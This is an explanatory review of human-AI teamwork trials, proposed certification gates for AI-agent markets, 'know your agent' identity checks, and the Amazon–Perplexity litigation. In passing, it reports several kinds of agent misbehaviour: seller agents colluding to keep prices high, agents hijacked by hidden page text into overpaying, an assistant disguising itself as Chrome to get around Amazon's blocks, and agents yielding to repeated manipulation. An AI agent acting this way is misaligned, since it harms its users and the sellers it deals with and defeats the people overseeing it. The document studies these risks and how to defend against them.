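*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean the combination did better.

| Combination compared with | Experiments or tasks | Average difference |
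|---|---|---|
| People alone | All | +0.64 |
| The better of people or AI alone | All | −0.23 |
| The better of people or AI alone | Making decisions | −0.27 |
| The better of people or AI alone | Creating content | +0.19 |
| The better of people or AI alone | People better alone | +0.46 |
| The better of people or AI alone | AI better alone | −0.54 |

The gain for creating content could be due to chance, but the difference between creating content and making decisions was significant. One experiment in the collection shows that the benefit of combining people and AI can depend on which is better alone. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are worse at a task are also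 worse at judging when to trust the AI.

The right comparison depends on the employer's options. A hospital that must keep a doctor in charge would compare a doctor using the AI with a doctor working alone. A company that could let the AI do the whole job should also compare the human-AI team with the AI alone.

These averages may understate how well people work with AI once they have had time to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the same collection and found that the typical study lasted one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Studies with feedback did better on average (+0.12, against −0.17 without it). This evidence is tentative because none of the studies assigned feedback at random.

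### Trials with employees and customers

More recent experiments use language models that can contribute to most of a task. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly paired people with either another person or an agent built on GPT-4o, without telling them which. The 2,234 participants had 40 minutes to make as many advertisements as they could for a think tank's report. The agent could chat, write text, and choose or generate images, but only people could submit an advertisement.

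People with an agent made 50% more advertisements each than people with a human partner. But a human pair has two workers, so one person with an agent made only about three-quarters as many as a pair did. Independent raters preferred the text from teams with an agent and the images from human pairs. Advertisements from teams with an agent were also more alike. When Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, they found no clear difference in clicks, cost per click or reading time. Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so it can't show how much the agent added to one person's work.

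*The Cybernetic Teammate* studied 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, who spent a day in 2024 developing product ideas, alone or in pairs of one commercial and one research specialist. Some had a chat tool based on GPT-4. Experts scored the proposals without knowing who had used it. The table shows proposal quality in standard deviations above that of people working alone without AI.

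| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 0.37 |
| Two-person team | 0.24 | 0.39 |

The tool clearly helped individuals, but it raised the teams' score by only 0.15, which could be chance. A company that tested it on individuals might have overestimated how much it would help teams. Models have improved greatly since both experiments, so these effect sizes are probably out of date.

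*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in ordinary customer service work at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. For 17 days in August 2024, 302 of 647 workers, chosen at random, supervised an agent that handled standard enquiries while they answered the rest themselves. The other workers handled all enquiries without the agent.

Standard enquiries took 16.8% less time with the agent, but customers' ratings fell by 0.41 on a five-point scale. Ratings rose by 0.09 on the other enquiries, which the agent did not handle, apparently because workers had more attention to give them. Standard enquiries made up 5.8% of the total. Overall, conversations were 3.2% shorter, with no clear change in ratings or in how often customers came back with the same problem. A test of only the agent's conversations would have missed the improvement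 in ratings on the other enquiries.

The results also depended on when people stepped in. When software detected a frustrated customer and passed the conversation to a worker, ratings were 0.93 lower than in similar conversations that a person handled throughout. The gap was 0.52 when the worker chose to take over, which usually happened earlier. An employer is therefore testing its handover rules along with the agent.

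*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, who worked in pairs and all had Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Half the pairs worked as they liked. The others had to discuss the task on a video call and let Copilot write a draft from the transcript, and they produced fewer and worse documents. But they all worked in the afternoon and the other pairs in the morning, which may explain part of the difference. Also, only 37 people used the required method as intended, and 77 couldn't meet their partners online.

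### How a workplace trial would run

The employer would randomly assign whole teams to work with or without the agent, and run both groups over the same weeks. If managers chose the teams, or teams volunteered, the agent might go mostly to skilled or enthusiastic people. Teams that work closely together should be in the same group. If an agent lowered output from 100 to 92 both in its own team and in a neighbouring team without one, comparing the two teams would show no effect.

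A small benefit takes many teams to detect. A common rule of thumb puts the number needed in each group at about

16/d²

where d is the expected effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.5 requires 64 teams in each group, but one of 0.15, like the difference between Procter & Gamble's teams, requires about 700. That experiment had 115 teams without AI and 126 with it. Measuring every team before the trial helps, as Alibaba did for two weeks. If earlier results predict later ones with a correlation of 0.8, the requirement falls from about 700 to about 250. Most employers have fewer teams than that, so they could detect large harms or benefits but not small ones.

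The employer also needs to choose a team-level measure before the trial starts. Otherwise a manager could cite the text ratings to argue for Ju and Aral's agent, or the images to argue against it. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), an audit of research on human-AI teams, warns against treating trust in the AI or faster individual decisions as evidence that a team performs better. A support department might measure the number of problems solved per hour of staff time, counting a problem as solved only if the customer doesn't return within a week. The measure should cover the whole department's work, including enquiries the agent never handles, and every team assigned to the agent, including those that stop using it.

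People need time to adapt. Anyone who judged the video game program after one round would have rejected it, though its disadvantage disappeared five rounds later. The employer could base its decision mainly on the later weeks, but it should still count the output lost in the early ones. If an agent lowers output by 8% for four weeks and then raises it by 2%, the team needs 16 weeks at the higher level to make up the loss.

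A stopping rule defines when the employer will end the trial early. The employer might withdraw the agent immediately after a serious error, or if repeat complaints exceed the other group's by an agreed margin for two weeks. Stopping at the first good result is riskier. If an agent has no effect and the employer checks ten times at the usual 5% threshold, nearly one trial in five will show a "significant" difference. The employer should therefore fix the date of the final comparison in advance, or require stronger evidence at each early check.

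A skill benchmark can't replace this trial because, like any solo test, it doesn't measure how the other members respond. It would have favoured the video game's automated player, for example. But an employer could use a benchmark to cheaply rule out agents that can't do the job at all before trying the rest.

### When the agent changes during the trial

The main practical objection to these trials is that developers release new models every few months, so a trial may test an agent that nobody will use. Even in *Out of sync* (2026), which studied an AI teammate in 17 student teams for only five weeks, the agent's configuration changed partway through.

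Publishing accounts for part of the delay. Alibaba's trial took a month, including two weeks of baseline measurements, but the paper appeared almost two years later. An employer with thousands of workers could get an answer from its own trial before the next model arrived. It could also keep one version for the whole trial, though it would then be using an older model for longer.

A large employer can do better by keeping the comparison running. To test each update, it would give the new version to a random set of teams while others kept the previous one, and leave a few teams without any agent. Teams should take turns going without an agent, since they might miss a real benefit, and the employer would have to check that their members weren't using other AI tools privately. A small firm with four teams can't do this and would have to rely on trials at similar firms.

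Some findings may also hold after the model is replaced. If workers put less effort into conversations they receive after the customer is already angry, an earlier handover will probably help with the next agent too. Findings about whether to include an agent at all are less likely to last, because a newer model may outperform its human partners.

### Adoption the next day

Alibaba comes closest to a documented case of an employer using such a test before adopting an agent. It assigned workers at random, compared results across all their work, and gave the agent to every worker the day after the trial ended. But Wang and colleagues don't report that the rollout depended on the result, and one day leaves little time to analyse hundreds of thousands of conversations, so the company may already have decided to adopt the agent. Alibaba also randomised individual workers, who dealt with customers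 independently, so the trial didn't test how an agent affects a close-knit team.

Other companies have used trials to learn about an agent rather than to decide whether to admit it. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) describes an agent that joined more than 20 teams at a large technology company for five months, while its developers used the teams' experience to improve it. No company in these studies is reported to have set a target in advance for the team's results that an agent had to meet to stay. Some firms may do this privately, since they have little reason to publish a trial in which they rejected an agent.

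## Proposed entry conditions for agent markets

An employer trying out an agent knows which team it will join. In a market where most buyers and sellers are AI agents, the membership could change every hour, and nobody could run a month-long trial for each applicant. Several researchers have therefore proposed conditions that any agent would have to meet before trading.

### Four layers of defence

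*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) starts from the possibility that a group of agents could do things that none of its members can do alone. A group might write a financial report by having one agent find company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them. At the extreme, a network of limited agents might match people at any routine task, and tests of the individual agents would not reveal this ability.

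Entry conditions are therefore only one of four layers of defence they propose. The others are the market's own rules, monitoring by software and independent people, and outside regulation such as liability law and insurance. The layers work well together only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each lets through one dangerous agent in ten. If the failures are unrelated, one in 10,000 gets past all four, but if the same trick defeats every layer, one in ten does.

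| Condition for entry | Why it is hard to meet |
|---|---|
| The agent withstands hostile inputs and sudden changes | Attacks improve, so the tests have to as well |
| Authorised overseers can stop it safely | It may have passed work to other agents, which also have to stop |
| It runs in its own sandbox, with checks before it acts on the market | Complete containment may be impossible |
| It pursues acceptable goals by acceptable means | Most training methods assume that the agent deals with people |
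| Auditors can follow how it reached its decisions | Methods for reading a model's internal workings can't yet replace tests of behaviour |
| It recognises attempts by other agents to manipulate it | An attacker can try many versions of the same trick |

An agent that meets the robustness standard would receive a certificate and have to earn it again periodically as the tests improve. An agent that hasn't changed could therefore lose its certificate because researchers have discovered a new kind of attack. Trading algorithms and Wikipedia's bots, by contrast, are mostly retested when the program or its task changes.

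Safety checks also take time and computing power, so a careful agent may lose business to a careless one. Tomašev and colleagues want certified agents to be able to charge more, which would require customers to notice and value the certificate. They also propose requiring agents to deposit money before taking on high-stakes work, and letting insurers refuse cover to agents without adequate controls.

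Some of the proposed market rules deal with harms that a certificate can't. An agent that fills a shared database with repetitive text makes searching slower and less accurate for everyone, so one suggested rule is a fee that rises with the amount of repetition. A fee would also solve the crowding problem in the invented example of agents sharing a resource, where a certificate couldn't distinguish between the agents because they are identical. Each newcomer would pay a fee equal to the total earnings the agents already inside lose when it enters. The fifth agent earns 5 and reduces the others' combined earnings by 4, so it pays the fee and enters. The sixth earns 4 and reduces the others' combined earnings by 5, so it stays out.

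### Keeping a crash inside the agent market

A market could also limit the damage that admitted agents do outside it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses "sandbox economy" for any set of markets where agents trade with one another, even if nothing separates it from the human economy. Its "permeability" is how connected the two economies are. Automated trading is thought to have caused the 2010 flash crash, a sudden collapse in share prices. In a highly permeable market, a similar failure could spread to ordinary businesses.

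One way to reduce permeability is to give agents their own currency. Agents could then trade with one another at high speed, while regulators supervised the points where people exchange that currency for ordinary money. A market with no connection to the ordinary economy would be useless, since an agent in it couldn't book a real hotel room. For riskier sectors, the paper suggests that agents might first have to pass tests in a sealed market, a form of staged deployment.

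No single marketplace can choose how separate the agent economy is, because operators can take their agents to a less restrictive one. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect a large, highly connected agent economy to emerge unless many organisations coordinate to prevent it.

The later paper also proposes that people verify agents' outputs before they affect real systems, but acknowledges that the volume could overwhelm them. If a market made 10,000 deals a day and each took a minute to check, it would need about 21 people working eight-hour days. Checking only the largest deals would reduce the work, but an agent might then split a large deal into small ones, as traders have done to avoid limits on orders.

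### A gate that grants permission by tier

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes the most detailed gate. The gate sets an agent's permissions based on how well the agent follows rules and copes with pressure, not on how capable it is. Three tests, all from Baxi's earlier work, each give a score from 0 to 1.

The constraint test checks whether an agent still obeys instructions as the information it receives gets shorter. It uses five levels of compression and keeps only the worst score. When Baxi tested nine models, most violations came at medium compression (around 27 words).

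The fabrication test questions the agent over five turns and ends with a made-up claim. The score averages the agent's resistance to fabrications and its stability under questioning. The formula as printed would reward an agent for accepting fabrications, but a note beside it says to use the opposite value in practice.

The dilemma test puts pressure on the agent's answer to an ethical problem, also over five turns. Its score is

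A × I × (1 − R) × (1 − P)

where A is 1 if the agent changes its position or lowers its confidence by at least 2 points, and 0 otherwise. I measures how well it uses new information, R how inflexible its reasoning is, and P how far its ethical language is only for show. An agent that never wavers scores 0, even if it was right. This is an odd requirement for a purchasing agent, which should often hold firm against a pushy seller.

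The paper ranks five kinds of economic activity by risk, each with a larger budget than the last. The pass marks in this table are invented because the paper gives none, and for simplicity they are the same for every test.

| Tier | Riskiest activity allowed | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small, pre-approved tasks | 0.30 |
| 2 | Contracts with verified objectives | 0.50 |
| 3 | Negotiating its own contracts | 0.70 |
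| 4 | Creating other agents and delegating to them | 0.85 |
| 5 | Modifying itself and expanding its abilities | 0.95 |

Suppose an agent that buys office supplies applies. On the constraint test it scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.72, 0.88 and 0.96 at the five levels. The worst of these, 0.72, is enough for tier 3, although the average would have reached tier 4. On the fabrication test it scores 0.90 for resistance and 0.86 for stability, an average of 0.88, which is enough for tier 4. On the dilemma test it changes its position and scores

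1 × 0.80 × (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.20) = 0.576

which is enough only for tier 2. The gate takes the lowest of the three results:

min(3, 4, 2) = 2

The agent may therefore accept contracts with verified objectives but may not negotiate its own contracts. Improving its constraint score wouldn't change this, because Baxi doesn't let strength in one test make up for weakness in another.

The gate also discounts old results by multiplying each score by e^(−λt) after t months, where λ is the rate of decay. If λ is 0.02, the dilemma score falls from 0.576 to 0.50 after about seven months, and the agent drops to tier 1 unless it passes a new test. Surprise audits become more likely as time passes, especially at higher tiers. A high rate of invented answers triggers a full retest.

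Any change to the model's architecture or weights voids the certification, so retraining can't go unnoticed, whereas it might at a trading firm. But this check does not cover the operator's instructions, and a single sentence in those was enough to make GPT-4 set higher prices.

### What the proofs assume

Baxi proves that the penalties an agent could owe on its current contracts never exceed the budget for its tier. The proof follows almost directly from the rule that sets the budget, and it assumes that the market can enforce that rule even when an agent with existing contracts drops a tier. The limit doesn't cover harm to anyone outside those contracts, such as shoppers who pay more because sellers' agents collude.

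Baxi concludes in a second proof that operators earn more by improving an agent's weakest test score than by making it more capable. The proof assumes that every tier has work, that higher tiers pay better and that no more agents qualify for a higher tier than for a lower one. It also assumes that each tier's work is divided equally among the qualified agents, so an excellent agent earns no more than a mediocre one. Real customers would usually pay more for quality. Baxi acknowledges that the incentive weakens if most demand is for simple tasks or too many agents reach the top tiers.

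The last main result, that the market never becomes less safe as it grows, doesn't follow from its proof. Safety here means the average of the agents' weakest scores, weighted by the penalties they could owe. The proof shows only that a newcomer adds a positive amount to the total, and a newcomer can do that while lowering the average. Suppose ten agents each have a weakest score of 0.9 and could owe equal penalties. If an eleventh enters with a weakest score of 0.6 and the same possible penalties, the average falls to about 0.87.

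Even a correct version of this result would not show that the group performs well. The tests examine one agent at a time, so high-scoring agents could still fix prices or overload a shared resource together. Baxi proves that a chain of agents delegating to one another can't get a higher tier than its weakest member. That limit would keep an unqualified agent from borrowing another's permissions, but two qualified sellers could still both keep their prices high.

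Baxi admits several limits. The gate covers only tasks whose results a machine can verify, which rules out most creative work and strategic advice. Full audits are expensive, and coordinated groups may find ways to manipulate the market. It is also unclear who should set the pass marks. Powerful members might influence a central authority to keep newcomers out, while agents with a vote might lower the standard. An automatic rule based on the members' scores would give operators a reason to manipulate those scores.

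### Suspension, repair and return

A market also needs rules for what happens when a certified agent changes or misbehaves. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) lists six possible states for an agent's certificate: uncertified, provisionally certified, fully certified, under review, suspended and revoked.

To detect unannounced updates by the developer of the language model behind the purchasing agent, Ruan would have the market periodically send the agent a standard set of questions and look for changes in the pattern of answers. A clear change would suspend the agent and start a new test. The agent would take a shorter test and keep its identity after a minor update. A major update would require full certification under a new identity, and the agent's existing contracts would either end or move to that identity with every party's consent. These requirements would give operators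 a strong reason to classify an update as minor.

Some agents may also need review even if they have not changed. Ruan cites an agent that resisted twelve attempts at manipulation before giving in, and proposes monitoring for this kind of gradual weakening. The market would first raise an alert, then restrict the agent's tools and require human approval for important actions, and finally freeze the agent.

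To return, a suspended agent would have to provide evidence that the problem was fixed. Ruan wants a formal proof that a repaired agent can always regain full certification and that no new contract can name a revoked agent. Details still to be worked out include what happens to an agent's current contracts during a suspension. Ruan also works for the NetX Foundation, and agents would have to deposit the foundation's digital token. The suggested starting point is a deposit of 100 tokens, with 5% deducted for each violation.

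*Delegation Rights* (2026) is more specific about fair treatment. It would let a platform suspend an agent at once if the danger is immediate and severe. If the problem is disputed or fixable, the operator would get notice, a chance to correct it, an appeal and a new test. This would be difficult to combine with the hidden monitoring thresholds that Tomašev and colleagues recommend to stop agents from staying just below them, because an operator can hardly appeal a suspension without learning what triggered it. The market could show the evidence to an independent reviewer instead, but the operator would then have to trust the reviewer.

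### Changing the market instead of the agent

Chen and colleagues argue that researchers put too much effort into trading agents and too little into market design. An agent that learns from its profits learns to do whatever the market rewards, so a certificate earned under one set of rules may mean little under another. They propose that designers choose the rules that maximise a stated goal for the whole market once all participants have adapted, while leaving no person worse off than under the existing rules. The goal corresponds to W, the collective outcome, and the condition about individuals prevents large gains for some from hiding losses for others.

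They tested the approach in their simulated prediction market, with contracts on whether 60 datasets would be released within 12 days. Ten people had strong agents, ten had weak ones and ten traded slowly for themselves. The designers could decide how to pay for evidence, how much to spend to keep trade possible, how carefully to review outcomes, and whether to process orders continuously or in batches. The market's score was how much the accuracy of its prices improved, minus half a point for every contract settled wrongly.

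The average score was 2.62 when each part of the market pursued its own goal and 4.69 when the researchers designed the parts together with the same budget. The joint design won in 37 of 40 simulated worlds. Almost all of the gain appears to come from processing orders in batches, which by itself raised the score from 2.53 to 4.69. The comparison depends on the researchers' assumption that an exchange on its own would choose continuous trading to increase its volume. A sensible exchange might have switched to batches without any joint design.

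In the simulation by Chen and colleagues, the advantage of designing evidence and outcome review together fell from 3.0 points to −0.3 as evidence became more useful for settling contracts. They had also predicted, before running it, that evidence could replace some of the review, which implied that the advantage would grow. A reviewer who had prepared for having no evidence still benefited when some arrived, so there was less to gain from coordinating the two parts.

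Another result supports their broader argument that a market's parts affect one another. Making trading as easy as possible added 0.37 points when it was the first improvement and nothing when it was the last. Perfecting the supply of evidence added 0.09 when done first and 0.33 when done last. A marketplace that tried one change at a time could easily reject one that would be more useful after other improvements.

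The benefit of batches also depended on who was trading. The two trading rules gave the same results when there were no slow traders, and batches no longer protected slow traders once Claude agents took part. The designers' safeguard for slow traders was weaker than the theory's because it limited their average loss rather than each trader's loss.

Changing the rules doesn't always work. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues added a "warden", a language model that could fine the sellers' agents. The average price fell from 1.67 to 1.64, a change well within the variation between runs, and stayed far above the competitive price of 1.47. The fines usually took only a few per cent of profits, so larger ones might have done more. Fines worked better in a separate experiment mentioned in the paper, in which sellers chose quantities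 instead of prices.

Chen and colleagues concede that certification can fix many failures without changing the market, and that the evidence of tacit collusion is a reason to certify agents before they make market decisions. They would not change the existing rules if certified agents achieve the goal under them.

The two approaches suit different problems. An agent that obeys commands hidden in a seller's description is unsafe in almost any market, so it makes sense to test for that before admission. Double promises, like the one over the tablet, are easier to prevent with a market rule. Collusion probably needs both, because it depends on the agents and on what they can gain by keeping prices high.

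### When every shopping agent switches at once

Some harms come from many agents making the same reasonable decision. Suppose 10,000 households have shopping agents that order coffee from two suppliers. Each supplier can send out 6,000 orders a day and normally gets 5,000. One supplier cuts its price by 1%, and all the agents switch to it. It can fill only 6,000 orders, so 4,000 households wait while the other supplier gets none. If the other supplier then cuts its own price, all the agents may switch back the next day.

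Each agent did what its owner wanted, and could truthfully be certified as doing so. Even measuring one agent's marginal effect in the real market would reveal little, because removing it would still leave 3,999 households waiting. The gatekeeper would have to treat all the agents that behave alike as one candidate and compare the market with and without the whole group to find the problem.

The marketplace could prevent the rush by showing how much stock is left, or by letting the price rise as orders come in. Whether anyone can impose such a rule depends on where the agents meet. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems that one organisation controls, shared environments where several organisations agree on rules, and open environments with no central authority. A shared marketplace can test agents and change its rules. On the open internet, nobody controls entry, so a supplier can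 limit its own orders but can't make other agents spread out their orders.

### What anyone has tried

None of these papers reports a real market that has used its proposed gate.

| Proposal | Tried so far | Still on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Tomašev and colleagues: layers of defence | Some parts, such as circuit breakers on stock exchanges | The full set of layers and the certificates |
| Baxi: tiers of permission | The three tests, on seven to nine models each | The pass marks, tiers, decay and surprise audits |
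| Ruan: states of a certificate | A case study of a design, without a live trial | The rules for moving between states |
| Riemer and colleagues: certificates for pricing | Simulated markets with two or three sellers | The certification test itself |
| Chen and colleagues: joint market design | Simulations, including six worlds with Claude agents | Any trial with real traders |

Baxi's gate would be fairly easy to try in one of the existing trial marketplaces. Researchers could assign the agents to tiers, let them trade under identical rules, and compare how often each tier broke promises or cost its customers money. If agents in tier 4 did as much damage as those in tier 2, the tests would be measuring the wrong things. They could then fill the market with high-scoring agents and check whether prices rose, which would show whether good individual scores lead to a good result for the group.

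## Identity checks and the power to refuse entry

Those certificates are not yet in use, but AI agents already fill in forms, send complaints and make some purchases for people. The organisations they deal with are starting with identity checks, usually called "know your agent" checks after the "know your customer" checks that banks make before opening an account.

### One request from start to finish

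*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for managers of public services and established businesses, recommends the same series of checks for every request with serious consequences. Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy a washing machine for at most £400 by Friday.

The shop first checks the operator's digital signature. The operator has a secret key, which its software uses to add a code to each request, and a public key, which anyone can use to check the code. If the code passes the check, the request came from someone who holds the secret key, and nobody altered it on the way. The shop rejects any request without a signature.

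The request also includes proof of the customer's permission, which specifies what the agent may do, how much it may spend and when the permission expires. The shop checks that the permission covers this exact purchase and that the customer hasn't cancelled it. The shop would accept an order for a £380 washing machine on Thursday, but it would refuse a £380 television because the permission doesn't cover it, and the same washing machine on Saturday because the permission would have expired.

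The shop then applies its own limits, whatever the permission allows. It may cap an agent's spending, or ask the customer to confirm anything unusual or irreversible. Loosemore wants this step because a hijacked agent won't keep to its permission, and can also do harm without exceeding it. For instance, hidden text on a seller's page could cause it to pay £399 for a machine worth £200. The request for confirmation must reach the customer by a route the agent doesn't control, since an agent that reads its user's email could otherwise approve its own purchase.

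If any check fails, the shop refuses the order and gives a reason. Otherwise, it fills the order and sends the customer a receipt, so they can see what the agent did and challenge it. India's order identifiers are similarly useful after a mistake, because they let an exchange trace a trade to one algorithm.

Payment companies have gone furthest with these checks. Andrew Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops standards for signing in. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), he argues that every agent needs a verifiable identity, and that a person must set limits on every transaction and be able to withdraw the agent's authority at any time. He cites Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent as contributions to a common standard. His organisation would benefit from such a standard, but the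 argument is sound, because few shops could afford to support a different form of permission for every operator.

Loosemore is more cautious about public services, and doesn't know whether an approach that suits payments will also suit benefits, health or housing. A shop can refund a mistaken purchase, but if an agent wrongly withdraws a claim for housing support, its user may lose their home before anyone corrects the record. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the American government had no common identity system for agents across its agencies in August, though the intelligence agencies' chief information officer planned to start pilots in the autumn.

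### Responsible operators, crowded services

A shop can use these checks to find out whom to hold responsible for an agent, but they don't measure the agent's effect on the group. Each of the 10,000 shopping agents that switched coffee suppliers at once could have had a valid signature and permission, and so could two sellers' agents that kept their prices high together.

Loosemore gives a real example of crowding that identity checks don't solve. In one Dutch municipality, objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a commercial AI platform began filing them. Even if every objection came from a willing homeowner and made a good argument, the municipality would still have had five times as many to deal with. The published cases of this kind involve people, campaigns and professional representatives who use AI, and Loosemore has found no flood of autonomous agents so far.

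Identity checks can still make a test of collective outcomes more accurate by helping the gatekeeper count the operators behind the members. Moltbook, the social network where TomWikiAssist continued its complaints, opened in January 2026 with an entry rule that concerned only whether the entrant was an AI agent. That rule doesn't distinguish a thousand independent agents from a thousand that one person controls. If ten people ran a hundred accounts each, 600 agreeing accounts might represent the views of only six people.

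Such a rule is also hard to enforce. Wikipedia's editors struggle to recognise an agent that writes like a person. A network for agents has trouble detecting people, who can write a post and have a program submit it. A signature wouldn't prove who wrote a post, but it would identify an operator the network could ask. It would help with counting only if operators couldn't easily register under many names.

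### Agents that don't declare themselves

An agent can use a service without presenting a signature. Some agents work in the user's own browser or phone apps, where the user is already logged in, so the service receives the same account details, cookies and device signals as it would from the user. Bot-detection software may sometimes detect signs of a program in the pattern of clicks, but it can't show whether the user asked for the action.

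Loosemore therefore advises services to treat a valid login as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human is acting. The briefing also recommends safeguards on actions themselves, such as spending caps, fresh confirmation, receipts and a way to undo mistakes. For example, a bank could hold every large first payment to a recipient for a day without knowing whether a person or a program ordered it. Europe's hard blocks on trading orders work the same way.

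These limits slow down people too, so a service will want to keep them for its riskiest actions. They usually apply to one account at a time. Suppose a ticket seller allows four tickets per customer. If 5,000 people send agents the moment sales open, the agents can take 20,000 tickets within the limit before anyone else has loaded the page. To prevent that, the seller would need a limit on the whole group, such as a lottery among everyone who applies in the first hour.

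### Amazon and Perplexity

Gatekeepers can more easily refuse an agent that has been declared, so some operators have a reason not to declare theirs. Amazon has been fighting over this with Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account.

*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer to Perplexity, gives Amazon's side of the dispute. According to the letter, Perplexity agreed in late 2024 to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies had agreed on terms. In August 2025 Amazon noticed Comet's assistant shopping there while identifying itself as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon blocked it, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) adds that Perplexity had declined to use a label that would have let Amazon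 recognise and block the assistant.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and California's equivalent. On 9 March 2026 a district court granted a temporary order against the company. The court reasoned that Amazon hadn't authorised the access, whatever its customers had allowed (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026).

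An appeals court overturned the order on 4 August and sent the case back. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the court found that the user, rather than Perplexity, had probably "accessed" Amazon's computers, with the help of Perplexity's tool. On that view, Amazon has no new entrant to assess, because it has already admitted the customer and the agent is the customer's tool. However, Retail Insight Network reports that the judges confined the decision to the facts before them and set no general principles for AI agents. They lifted an order against Perplexity but did not order Amazon to serve its assistant.

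The court rejected another request from Amazon on 10 September. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The evening before that filing, Amazon had begun blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. People who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" violated the conditions they had accepted as customers. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents.

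### Security and competition

On security, Amazon points out in its letter to Perplexity that Perplexity's terms let it collect customers' passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. Amazon also cites reports that outsiders could hijack Comet's assistant with hidden instructions or lead it to fraudulent websites. A store that can't tell the assistant from a person can't watch for these attacks or shut the assistant out when one succeeds. Amazon says it has had to spend money tracing the assistant's activity, and to do so again each time Perplexity got around a block.

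Amazon also argues that customers get worse service, because an agent may miss the best price or fail to offer delivery with an earlier order. Its spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, saying such apps should operate openly and accept a restaurant's decision not to take part. Meta partly answered the point about data in its launch announcement for Muse, which said that Muse can't see people's passwords or payment details because they stay in secure storage. But a store can't easily verify that from outside, which is a good reason to want an independent audit.

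The competition argument starts from Amazon's own interests. Amazon has a shopping agent, and *Amazon, Perplexity Wage Battle Over Importance Of Agentic AI Shopping Bots* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that it told the district court this agent was different from Perplexity's. Amazon also sells advertising, which an agent ignores if it goes straight to the cheapest suitable product. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports Perplexity's claim that Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads. If a dominant store can refuse every agent but its own, its customers can't choose an agent that works only for them.

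The appeals court gave this argument some support. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the court's opinion that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". The digital rights group EFF had urged the court to side with Perplexity, arguing that users operate the tool themselves and already have permission to use their accounts. EFF also argued that a shopper wouldn't need a store's approval to ask a friend to compare prices.

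Both arguments can be right, since a company may have real security concerns and also profit from acting on them. Some of Amazon's objections are consistent with either argument. For example, it complains that Muse bypasses the personalised parts of its shopping pages. Customers may miss useful suggestions as a result, but Amazon also loses a chance to influence what they buy. Amazon gives up some sales by refusing agents, so it presumably has a serious reason, but that reason could be preventing fraud or protecting its advertising.

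A better indication of whether security explains Amazon's refusals would be how it treats an agent that identifies itself and passes an independent security audit. If Amazon still refused that agent while its own agent did the same job under the same conditions, security would be a weak explanation. Amazon's position that a store may decide whether to take part suggests that it wants to keep the right to refuse even then. Operators who expect a refusal have little reason to identify their agents, and Amazon says it can't keep undeclared agents safe.

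### A bill to limit refusals

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, has proposed taking part of this decision away from the platforms. He released a draft of the AI AGENT Act in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July (U.S. Congress, *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026*, 2026). It then went to the Senate's commerce committee. The June draft divides the gatekeeper's work between several bodies (Warner, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026).

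| Who | Main role in the June draft |
|---|---|
| Platforms with over 50 million US customers | Let users choose a registered agent, and admit it on fair terms |
| Operators | Register, protect users' data, and act in users' interests |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Register and remove operators, and review refusals |
| Independent certifiers | Publish standards and assess operators periodically |

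Under the draft, the FTC may let operators register by declaring that they comply. The FTC or a certifier then has 180 days to evaluate the registration, and the draft doesn't clearly make the agent wait for the result. An agent might therefore operate for six months with no vetting beyond its operator's declaration.

Certification is optional for operators, but a certified operator gets the benefit of the doubt if accused of breaching its duties. A certifier can't take most of its revenue from any single operator or platform. It could still take a fifth of its revenue from each of five operators, and so depend entirely on the companies it assesses.

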